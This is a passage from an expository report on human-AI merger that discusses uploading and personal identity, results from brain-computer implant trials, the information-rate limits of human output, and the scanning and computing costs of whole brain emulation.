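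Chalmers considers this the best reply available to optimists about uploading, but BioDave would find it hard to accept. Suppose he is told after the scan that he has three days to live, but that DigiDave is in excellent health. Parfit thought that having a replica in such a case is about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in his position would surely be terrified, and Parfit has to say they are mistaken. Chalmers suspects that without a deep fact about survival, our special concern for our own future has no rational basis, though he says he could never give it up. If people came to care about their uploaded selves as they now care about next year's biological self, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival.

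### Replacing Dave slowly

Replacing the brain in stages leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work identically. Losing 1 percent doesn't turn him into someone else, so he is still Dave after one month, and by the same reasoning after two. After 100 months his brain is wholly artificial and he is still Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to name the month in which he died, and then the neuron whose replacement killed him. If losing one neuron can kill a person, the ordinary death of brain cells may be killing us all without our noticing.

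Chalmers then imagines speeding the process up. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. The limiting case is replacing everything at once, which is destructive uploading.

It is easy to distrust an argument that adds up tiny steps, because the same reasoning shows that removing grains of sand never gets rid of a heap. Dave might survive to a lesser degree each month until very little of him was left. Chalmers has a better argument for the slow version, that Dave could be awake throughout. If his consciousness continues unbroken from the first swap to the last, it is hard to say that he died along the way. This doesn't help with the instant version, which has no such continuity. It also depends on the tulip argument, because Dave's consciousness would not be continuous if it faded out during the swaps.

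Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival and calls it the safest method. He would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading.

### Schneider's argument

Schneider takes her example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour that could kill him at any time, and he pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when the scan ends he is still in his old body with the tumour. The android takes over his legal identity, and Jake leaves for a colony on the moon where the originals live out their lives.

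The man and the android both have Jake's pattern, but only one of them can be Jake, so having the pattern is not enough. Schneider considers adding a second condition, that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. The man who walked out of the laboratory and flew to the moon meets this condition, but the android does not, because it started up elsewhere. The condition also rules out every other upload made by scanning, even when the original does not survive. The company's customers would die and be replaced by someone else, and few people would pay for that.

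Schneider had made a similar argument earlier with the philosopher Joseph Corabi, and Chalmers replied that objects can move discontinuously. A university can relocate by decree without passing through the towns in between, as he supposes Yale did when it moved to New Haven, and databases routinely move this way. The examples are sound, but a university's location depends largely on what people agree it is, and Jake's problem in the scanner would remain whatever people agreed. Chalmers has a stronger case with gradual uploading, in which the person moves one neuron at a time, without a jump.

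Her wider warning also applies to people who never upload. A chip that replaced the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness might end it, if the biological theorists are right. Even if it didn't, someone who accepted enough improvements might stop being the person who had wanted them. This is a particular problem for patternists. If you are your pattern, you survive an enhancement only if it preserves that pattern, and it is hard to see how Kurzweil's millionfold increase in intelligence could do that.

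The usual reply is that ordinary life also changes us greatly. An adult of forty shares few memories and almost no opinions with the child of four, yet nobody thinks the child has died. Chalmers applies this reasoning to enhancement. He thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives if their mind changes one component at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before, even if the final design is wholly different.

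This shows that a person can survive a large total change, but not that a person survives every gradual one. Dementia is gradual, and families often say that they lost the person well before the death. Whether an enhancement is more like growing up or more like dementia therefore depends on what it changes, not only on how slowly it happens.

### What philosophers think

In a 2020 survey, 1,016 academic philosophers answered a question about whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 54 percent accepted or leaned towards death, 27 percent towards survival, and 19 percent gave some other answer. Another 99 skipped the question or did not know the topic well enough. Only about a sixth of the survey's 1,785 respondents were assigned the question and the rest could volunteer to answer it, but the volunteers don't seem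 to have distorted the result. Counting people who skipped it, 52 percent of the assigned group chose death, compared with 49 percent of everyone who saw the question.

The same survey asked about a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. 40 percent of respondents said the person would die, and 35 percent said the person would survive. A teletransported person would still have a living brain, so the greater opposition to uploading probably reflects doubts about replacing the brain with hardware as well as doubts about copying. Other answers fit this explanation, since only 33 percent favoured functionalism about consciousness and 67 percent said that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese.

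Philosophers are more open to the idea that machines could be conscious than to the idea that a person could survive as one. Of those surveyed, 39 percent thought some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27 percent rejected the idea. AI researchers appear more confident. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of 582 researchers expected conscious AI by 2100.

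The weight a vote of philosophers deserves is debatable, since their answers mostly follow from the theories they already hold. Chalmers reported that in the earlier 2009 survey, 67 percent of those with a psychological view of identity thought people would survive teletransportation, compared with 12 percent of those with a biological view. The uploading question also didn't specify whether the replacement was gradual or instant, and Chalmers would treat the two cases quite differently. Still, twice as many philosophers think uploading is death as think it is survival, although transhumanists often present the pattern view as what any scientifically minded person would believe.

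### What merging could save if a premise fails

If software can't be conscious, destructive uploading kills the person and leaves behind a very good imitation. Gradually replacing the brain with digital parts would be no safer, because the patient's conscious experience would fade while she continued to say she felt fine.

If software can be conscious but identity doesn't carry over, an upload is a new person who wrongly believes they had a life before the scan. Backups then don't protect anyone from death. In the earlier example, the man who saved his state on Monday and died on Tuesday stays dead, and his family gets someone who remembers being him. They may be glad to have this new person, but the man wanted the backup so that he would survive. Gradual replacement could still preserve a person in this case, unless survival requires a living brain.

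Implants that leave the brain in place and everyday work with AI don't require either premise to be true. They also offer little escape from death, because the person still depends on biological parts that age.

No proposed experiment would distinguish between these possibilities. An upload would remember going in for the procedure, feel or appear to feel like the same person, and say that it had worked, whether the transhumanists, Seth or Schneider were right. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, doubts about their consciousness and survival will come to seem ridiculous. He is probably correct, but people would be just as convinced if the doubters were right, so a growing number of reported successes would give the next person considering the procedure almost no evidence about whether it works.

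The uncertainty matters more to people who have more to lose. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable tumour, loses little by trying even a method that he thinks will probably fail. A healthy woman of thirty who lets a scanner destroy her brain risks fifty years of life on a disputed theory. If a harmless scan existed, she could take it, go on living and leave instructions to run the file after her death. If the closest-continuer view is right, she would then wake up in the computer with no memory of anything after the scan. If Schneider is right, she would not wake up, but she would still have lived those fifty years.

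## Brain implants that link people to AI

People who add an implant keep their own brain, so their survival doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness being right, as it would with an artificial brain or an upload. Implants also already exist, while artificial brains and uploads do not. People with paralysis have used them to type, speak and hold down a job. So far, though, the devices serve the same purpose as a keyboard and mouse, and making them faster may not change that.

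### From a neuron to a command

The best-documented implant is from the University of California, Davis. Its user, a man with ALS who was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023, averaged 56 words a minute. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage between his brain and the screen.

1. Surgeons placed four small silicon arrays in the part of his cortex, the brain's outer layer, that controls the muscles of speech. Each array has 64 electrodes on needles 1.5 millimetres long, which pick up voltages from neurons close by. Wires carry the signals out through his skull.
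2. Neurons communicate in spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A computer samples each electrode 30,000 times a second and counts a spike whenever the voltage dips to 4.5 times the usual size of the background noise. It also measures the strength of the signal, so 256 electrodes yield 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
3. A decoder, which is a neural network, turns those numbers into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English, with a new estimate every 80 milliseconds.
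4. A language model looks for the likeliest sequence of words that fits the sounds, from a vocabulary of 125,000. When he finishes a sentence, a larger model ranks the best candidates again.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own from before the illness can read them out. He can also paste them into an email. In Neuralink's prototype, decoded words go to Grok as instructions.

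The language model corrects for a lot of noise in the signal, but its mistakes are also in fluent English. One sentence the man rated "mostly correct" read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A reader cannot tell from the grammar which words came from his brain and which the model predicted.

### Why implants decode attempts rather than thoughts

A decoder has to learn from examples. Researchers show the man a sentence, he tries to say it, and they train the decoder to match his recorded brain activity to the sounds he was attempting. They can do the same with finger movements, but not with a vague doubt about a friend, because nobody knows exactly when the doubt began or what it consisted of, so nobody can label the recording.

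The motor cortex, which sends instructions to the muscles, is a convenient place to record brain activity. Much of it lies near the surface of the brain, and it keeps producing instructions after a spinal injury, even if they no longer reach the muscles. An implant there detects actions that a person has already decided on and is trying to carry out.

These implants have come closest to picking up thoughts by decoding inner speech, the silent talking that many people do in their heads. Researchers are interested in it partly because trying to speak with paralysed muscles is tiring. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. Saying a word silently produced a weaker version of the pattern of brain activity seen when they tried to say it aloud. Three participants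 then imagined whole sentences, which a computer decoded in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14 and 33 percent of the words wrong. For the two who also tried the full vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got between 26 and 54 percent wrong.

The researchers had supplied those sentences, and people's own thoughts were much harder to decode. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoder produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. When participants thought about something like a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish.

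Privacy remains a concern despite these results. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could pick up inner speech at better than chance. They also found a separate signal that marks the intention to move, and used it to train a decoder to ignore inner speech. Another version stayed locked until the user silently said a keyword. Both safeguards worked well in their tests. Still, inner speech is thought already put into words, so an implant that decoded it perfectly would miss any thinking that happens without words.

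### What the trials have achieved

The implant has changed the life of the man in the Davis trial. Before it, he communicated at about seven words a minute, through a trained interpreter or with a head-controlled mouse. Over 19 months he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. Once the trial's rules allowed his carers to connect the equipment themselves, he used it on 364 of 397 days. The equipment is still a cart of computers that he cannot take out of the house, and Card and colleagues warn that other people may not get the same results.

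When he copied sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99 percent of the words right, but in everyday use it got only 53 percent of his sentences completely right. The figures differ partly because one counts words and the other counts whole sentences. His sentences averaged nearly 11 words, so even at 99 percent accuracy per word, about one in ten would contain a mistake. The 99 percent figure also comes from tests in which he tried to make sounds, at about 31 words a minute. He came to prefer mouthing the words silently, which took less effort. In the tests, this raised his speed to about 50 words a minute but lowered accuracy to 96.5 percent, at which about a third of 11-word sentences would contain a mistake. Fatigue, longer sentences and less predictable topics probably account for much of the remaining difference.

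Typing is slower but can be very accurate. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a keyboard tested on two people in the BrainGate trial, which the Davis man also joined. Each participant tried to move their fingers, and a decoder translated these attempts into keystrokes. The faster participant reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6 percent of words wrong. He has a spinal cord injury and can still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The slower participant reached 47 characters a minute at 81 percent accuracy, compared with 110 characters a minute for the faster, Smithsonian Magazine reported.

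The faster typist had started at only 30 to 40 characters a minute. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* attributes his progress to practice at typing with fingers he couldn't move, because the decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy hardly changed while he sped up. Evidently the brain adapts to an implant just as the implant adapts to the brain, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use one for more than typing.

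Neuralink has the most participants, but most of what outsiders know about its results comes from the company. *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials* (Santhosh, 2026) reports that the company had 21 people in its trials in January 2026 and said it had recorded no serious harm from the device. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) gives a count of 26 in June, but the number comes from a post on X and Neuralink does not appear to have confirmed it. Some electrodes came loose in the first recipient, and only 39 percent were working in the second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink rewrote its software to get more from the first man's remaining signals.

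On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant in its speech trial had reached 75 words a minute in his first week, with 5.8 percent of words wrong. If this result holds up, it is a better combination of speed and accuracy than the university teams reported in 2023. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, pointed out that the company hadn't published a full paper. It was also unclear whether 75 was his average or his best, and whether he was reading set sentences or talking freely. In the Davis trial, copying set sentences was near-perfect, but almost half the sentences in conversation contained an error.

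The link to Grok is at an even earlier stage, and Neuralink has given no detailed accuracy figures for it. Chip.pl described new software from the same home visit that detects when the man is trying to speak, so he no longer has to press a button to start and stop.

The table compares the main results.

| Implant | People behind the figure | Words a minute | Errors | Where the figure comes from |
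|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 1 | 62 | 23.8% of words | Peer-reviewed paper, as 江流川 reports it |
| University of California, San Francisco, speech implant, 2023 | 1 | 78 | 25% of words | Peer-reviewed paper, as Scientific American reports it |
| BrainGate typing, 2026 | 1 of 2 | 22 | 1.6% of words | Jude and colleagues, peer-reviewed |
| Davis speech implant, 2026 | 1 | 56 | An error in 47% of everyday sentences | Card and colleagues, peer-reviewed |
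| Neuralink speech implant, 2026 | 1 | 75 | 5.8% of words | Company announcement |

Each of these results comes from one person, and the teams chose different tests. As of March 2026, US regulators had not approved any such implant for people with paralysis, but China had recently approved one for a form of partial paralysis, according to Scientific American.

### Bits per second, in people and in sheep

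Engineers often compare implants in bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of 1,024 squares on a screen conveys ten bits. The Davis man could also steer a cursor, and picked squares from a 14-by-14 grid at 2.9 bits a second, or roughly one correct square every two and a half seconds. With a camera that tracked his eyes, he reached 0.8. On a grid with larger squares, however, he was faster with the camera, at 2.6 bits a second against 1.7 with the implant. A device that needs no surgery can therefore be faster for some tasks, even for a paralysed man.

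Neuralink claims higher speeds. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays the company's announcements, reports that one participant controlled a cursor at more than 10 bits a second within his first week, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Neuralink also reported typing at 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and hopes to reach 140 through the speech trial. On these figures, the best users control a cursor about as fast as able-bodied people do, which is remarkable for someone who can't move his hands but gives a healthy person no reason to have brain surgery.

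Paradromics, a competitor in Texas, has announced a rate of more than 200 bits a second in tests on sheep. If people could send information to a computer at that rate, an implant would be far faster than any keyboard. Paradromics' *Think Fast* explains that the company put its implant in the animals' auditory cortex, the area that processes sound, and played them sequences of tones. Software guessed the tones from the recordings, and the company calculated how much information the guesses contained about what it had played. It reported the result in its own preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed.

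The test showed that the implant could still pick up detailed signals ten months after surgery, with a delay of only 56 milliseconds. But all of the information came from the loudspeaker, and the implant recovered it after it had passed through the sheep's ears. A person using a speech implant has to come up with the message, and nobody has shown that a person can do that at close to 200 bits a second.

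### Sending signals into the brain

In the trials so far, users see or hear the AI's answers. Electrodes can also put information directly into the brain, though crudely, by passing small currents that make nearby neurons fire.

Implants that send signals into the brain work best where researchers know what each point represents. Neighbouring points in the visual cortex correspond to neighbouring points in the field of view, so applying a current to one point makes a person see a spot of light in the corresponding place. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could recognise some letters made of these spots. Neuralink plans a vision implant called Blindsight. According to Tesla North, Musk said in January 2026 that human trials could begin once regulators agreed, and he compared the first images to early Atari graphics.

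The brain has a similar map for touch. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues gave a paralysed man a robotic arm that stimulated the touch area of his cortex when its hand gripped something. The typical time he needed to pick up and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10. In *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation*, Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues (2026) worked on movement and sensation together in a person whose arms and legs were completely paralysed. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* notes that artificial sensations are useful only if people can tell them apart and the same signal keeps feeling the same.

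Memory implants are closer to what transhumanists want. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review of the field, lists memory devices as one of the field's main branches, alongside devices for movement, touch and sight. In the best-known trial, in 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories. The patients looked at pictures and later tried to recognise them. The researchers modelled how firing in one part of the hippocampus led to firing in the next when a patient remembered correctly. They then stimulated the second part with the pattern their model predicted. Patients remembered about a third better with the stimulation than without it.

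That pattern helped patients store pictures they were already looking at, but it didn't give them memories of pictures they had never seen. In a 2024 follow-up, some of the same researchers tested more specific patterns in 14 patients, using patterns for categories of picture such as animals or tools. Stimulation clearly changed memory in only about a fifth of the cases, and in some of those it made memory worse.

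Delivering an idea would be much harder, because there is no known map of ideas in the brain. What a person knows about Paris is probably spread over many regions, in a form that depends on everything else they know, so a pattern copied from one brain would mean little in another. Skills raise a further problem, because learning one, such as playing the piano, changes the strength of a vast number of connections between neurons. An electrode can make neurons fire, and repeated firing may strengthen some connections, but no one can control which connections change across a whole brain, or knows which ones should.

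### Merge Labs and injected electronics

Sam Altman's company, Merge Labs, is based on the view that electrodes will never be enough. It has raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Co-founder Alex Blania said that they had consulted every kind of scientist they could find and concluded that no existing approach would lead to what they wanted. The physical limits of electrodes support him, though he has reasons to talk down his rivals' technology. An electrode detects only nearby neurons, and pushing more electrodes deeper into the brain causes damage and scarring.

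Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound, which can travel many centimetres through tissue. On its own, ultrasound mainly shows changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons' activity by a second or so. The company therefore wants to give neurons proteins that would change how the cells reflect sound when they are active. It has not said how it would get the proteins into the cells. Core Memory presumes that it would use gene therapy, in which a harmless carrier such as a modified virus would deliver instructions for making the protein. The ultrasound device might sit on the membrane around the brain at first, and perhaps outside the head later.

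Most of this technology cannot yet be used on patients. No current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Sumner Norman, another founder, gave the resolution of ultrasound as 100 microns, a tenth of a millimetre. A cube of human cortex that size contains a few dozen neurons, so the device would detect the activity of small groups of neurons. That may be enough for some purposes, but it is far from showing what each neuron is doing. The company has published nothing on how fast its proteins would respond.

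Injected electronics have come closer to Kurzweil's nanobots. In 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached electronic devices about the width of a cell to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The immune cells carried the devices to a part of the brain that the researchers had inflamed beforehand. Infrared light from outside the head powered the devices, which stimulated the neurons around them without brain surgery.

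These devices can't record or send anything out, and they go where there is inflammation, which makes them a poor fit for healthy people. Also in 2025, engineers at Cornell University reported a wireless implant that does record. It is about 300 microns long, runs on light and worked in mice for more than a year, but it is far too big for a capillary and someone has to insert it. Kurzweil's plan needs a device the size of a blood cell that can both reach the brain through the bloodstream and record, along with some way to address billions of them separately. Still, researchers can now get working electronics into a brain through the bloodstream, which they couldn't do a few years ago.

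### Whether people can use a faster connection

Even a perfect implant might add little speed if the brain is slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion.

Their measure is how uncertain an observer would be about a person's next action, given what came before. If the possible actions have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

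H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + …)

An action that everybody can predict carries no information. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, compared with almost five if thirty keys were equally likely, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister got a similar result from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, which is 65 bits, and a champion memorised one in about five and a half seconds, or 12 bits a second.

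By the same calculation, the Davis man's 56 words a minute comes to nearly 5 bits a second, already almost half the limit, and Neuralink's 75 words a minute comes to just over 6, a little more than half. Zheng and Meister concluded that Musk might as well use a telephone, since its capacity already suits the speed at which people talk and think.

Estimates of the information rate of speech depend heavily on what one counts. Conversation at 160 words a minute comes to about 13 bits a second by the typist's method, whereas Paradromics puts transcribed speech at about 40. Assuming that listeners predict the next word less well raises the figure, even at the same speaking rate.

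In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected more broadly that the estimate leaves out most of the work of controlling a body. A woman running down a rocky path makes constant small corrections with dozens of muscles, and a keyboard would register none of them. Zheng and Meister can reasonably answer that they were measuring deliberate choices, but this narrows their claim, because an implant might then control a robotic body at well over 10 bits a second without helping its owner think any faster.

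The estimate of 10 bits a second covers what people do, but not everything they think. A person may have a rich mental image that would take minutes to describe, and if an implant could send the image itself, the typist's limit wouldn't apply. Zheng and Meister suspect that the richness is partly an illusion, since people who feel they can see a whole scene in detail often can't answer questions about it. Nobody has decoded enough of a person's thinking to settle this. For deliberate instructions to an AI, though, the estimate is probably right to within a factor of a few.

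### What a cognitive merger would need

For a person and an AI to think together, rather than exchange messages, an implant would have to detect ideas before the person put them into words. It would need to record from brain regions involved in reasoning and memory as well as those that control muscles, and researchers would need a way to label activity that nobody can cue. The device might learn over years of use by matching its owner's brain activity to the thoughts that followed. No trial has tested this, and a device trained this way would work only for its owner.

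Sending information from the AI to the brain would be even harder. The implant would have to deliver the AI's output as a pattern the brain could use in thinking, which nobody can do for anything more complex than a spot of light or a touch on a finger. The user would also need some way to recognise that the information came from the AI. A false belief that felt like a memory would be much harder to doubt than a bad suggestion on a screen, which people can reject because they know where it came from.

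A fairly simple experiment could show whether a future implant changes how people think. Researchers could give two groups of healthy people the same AI, one through the implant and one through an ordinary screen and keyboard, and set them problems that neither the people nor the AI can solve alone. If the implant group only finished a little sooner, the implant would just be a faster way to communicate with the AI, but solving problems that the other group couldn't would show that their thinking had changed.

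## Copying a brain into software

Brain implants can sample a living brain in only a few places. Whole brain emulation would remove that limit by copying the entire brain into a program. Engineers could read the state of every neuron, although they would still have to work out what the activity meant.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, describes three steps: scanning a brain, modelling it and running the model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), reviews developments since then. Scanning has become far cheaper, and the largest computers are now roughly big enough to run a simple model of a human brain. Modelling is the weakest step, because a map of a brain doesn't show how its parts behave, and shows even less about how they change when the brain learns.

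Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal process as the original. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or have forgotten it, as the writer would. By this definition, even a convincing chatbot trained on a dead relative's messages is a simulation.

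### Scanning the tissue

A technician first treats the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure. This kills the brain if it is not already dead. In the best-established method, a machine then cuts the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and an electron microscope photographs each slice. Software stacks the pictures, traces the neurons through them and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Finally, people look for places where the software has split one neuron in two or joined two into one.

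To follow the thinnest nerve fibres, the microscope has to record the tissue in cubes about 10 nanometres across. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 of these cubes. At two bytes per cube, the images take up one exabyte, which is a million terabytes. For a human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues give 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), gives half as much for both species, which would fit one byte per cube. One recent compression method shrinks such images up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing of fibres, which could bring a human brain down to about 20 exabytes.

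Imaging takes a long time. Max Schons, who led the 2025 review, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that 20 electron microscopes could photograph a mouse brain in about five years, or 100 machine-years (Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*). Zanichelli and colleagues think it would take 40 to 50 microscopes of a current type to do the job in the same time, or 200 to 250 machine-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so at the same speeds it would take between 240,000 and 600,000 machine-years. Finishing in five years would require at least 48,000 electron microscopes.

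The main alternative is expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells until everything in it is up to 20 times its original size. An ordinary light microscope can then show details that would otherwise be too small for it. Researchers can also use antibodies to label particular proteins that affect how a synapse behaves. Electron microscopes mostly can't show these proteins.

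In 2025 a team using one version of this method, called LICONN, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in six and a half hours. At that rate a whole mouse brain would take about 370 machine-years and a human brain about 890,000. Another light microscope records 56 times as many points per second, but not finely enough to trace every neuron. Nobody has built a system that combines its speed with LICONN's resolution, but such a system would need about 16,000 machine-years to image a human brain. If each machine cost as much as the faster microscope, $175,000 to $250,000, enough of them to finish in a year would cost roughly $3 billion to $4 billion, before staff, chemicals or storage.

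### Correcting the map

Until recently, correcting the software's mistakes looked much more expensive than taking the pictures. The Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The largest sample of human brain imaged in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, taken during epilepsy surgery. Reviewers spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected, and had finished 104 cells when the team first released the data. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take more than 300 billion hours.

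Google Research has since developed a tracing tool, PATHFINDER, that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. This would lower the Wellcome estimate for mapping a mouse brain to between $90 million and $260 million. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, is trying to make tracing mistakes less likely by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a distinct colour. Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although he also gives a figure in the low hundreds of millions.

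For the first human map, he multiplies by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion, with later maps costing tens of billions. This assumes that software does nearly all the proofreading. With only the 80-fold saving, proofreading alone would cost $90 billion to $260 billion by the same scaling. A $1 billion human map would require a total cost of about one cent per neuron, while proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

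These sums are enormous, but the technique works, and the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. Dead tissue also stays still, and researchers can store it for years before imaging it. Mapping a human brain might therefore require only enough money and time, but the next step requires more than that.

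### Turning a map into working neurons

Modellers treat each neuron as a small set of equations. One of the simplest versions, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, follows a voltage V that rises when signals arrive and drains away when they stop:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V0) + R × I(t)

Here V0 is the resting voltage, I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the cell's resistance and τ sets how quickly the charge drains. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires, its voltage resets, and each neuron it connects to receives some current. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments and calculate the current through different kinds of ion channel, the pores that let charged particles in and out.

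A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but mostly leaves out how strong each connection is and what effect it has. Modellers can estimate a connection's strength from the number or size of its synapses, and can often guess from a neuron's type whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours, but these estimates are fairly rough. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues tested how well anatomy predicts activity in the worm *C. elegans*. They activated neurons with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. More than 300 of the worm's signalling chemicals are neuropeptides, which computer models of the worm leave out.

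One remedy is to record a living brain first, then adjust the model until its activity matches the recording. But nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in the worm and about a million of the 70 million in a mouse. Microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer millimetre or so of a mouse's brain, and in people current methods record a few hundred neurons at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning in small animals how structure relates to activity, then using that knowledge to predict activity in larger brains from their structure alone. This might work, since different species share many kinds of cell and molecule, but no one has shown that it does.

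### Why learning is harder than firing

Researchers can test the rules for firing by injecting current into a cell through an electrode and observing the response within milliseconds. They can repeat the test on the same cell as often as they like. Learning changes the strength of synapses over minutes or hours, and the brain also grows and removes synapses over days. These changes depend on chemistry inside the cell, on sleep, and on substances such as dopamine that affect many neurons at once.

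To see a synapse and its molecules in full detail, researchers have to preserve the tissue, which stops the change they want to follow. They can compare synapses from different animals at different times, but not the same synapse before and after a change. Modellers have equations for learning, including a well-known rule that strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. But experimenters worked out such rules using artificial patterns of stimulation, and nobody knows how well they describe a brain during normal activity.

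Mistakes in these rules would also add up. If a model neuron fires slightly too late, the error may disappear in the brain's background noise. But if a learning rule strengthens some connections by an extra 1 percent every day, they will be 38 times too strong after a year unless something else corrects them. Real brains have mechanisms that keep activity within bounds, and an emulation would need those too. Getting these slightly wrong might produce a person whose mood or judgement drifts for no visible reason, as can happen to people on the wrong dose of a drug.

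Engineers could leave learning out of an emulation and keep every connection as it was in the scan. The emulation might follow a conversation for a while, but it would form no lasting memory of it. It would be worse off than most people with severe amnesia, who can still pick up new skills. This would be a serious defect for merger, because the person could never get used to being software.

### Computing power and memory

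To emulate a brain in real time, a computer has to update the model as fast as the brain changes, typically 10,000 times per second. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a human brain would require 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s (simple arithmetic operations per second). The range was wide mostly because nobody knew how much biological detail a model would need. Zanichelli and colleagues' web edition gives about 10^19 FLOP/s, near the bottom of that range. Much of the upper range would become plausible again if a working emulation had to track individual molecules.

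The table lists what copying a mouse brain and a human brain would require. The human figures for microscope time are the mouse figures scaled up by brain volume.

| | Mouse | Human | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Images at 10 nanometres | 1 exabyte | 2,000–2,800 exabytes | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Electron microscope time | 100–250 machine-years | 240,000–600,000 machine-years | Wellcome Trust; Zanichelli and colleagues |
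| First wiring map | $100 million to low hundreds of millions | About $100 billion | Schons |
| Memory while running | 1–2 terabytes | 1,000–3,000 terabytes | Zanichelli and colleagues, web edition |
| Computing speed | 0.5–1 × 10^16 FLOP/s | About 10^19 FLOP/s | Zanichelli and colleagues, web edition |
| Graphics chips | About 20 | About 20,000 | Schons |

The speed estimates are uncertain. A figure caption in the full report puts a mouse brain at about 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 50 times less than the web edition does. But the number of chips depends more on memory, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse, including inactive ones. An H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes would fill 12,500 to 37,500 of them. An informal 2026 memo, drafted with AI help, gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000, but it draws on the same report,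 so it is hardly independent confirmation.

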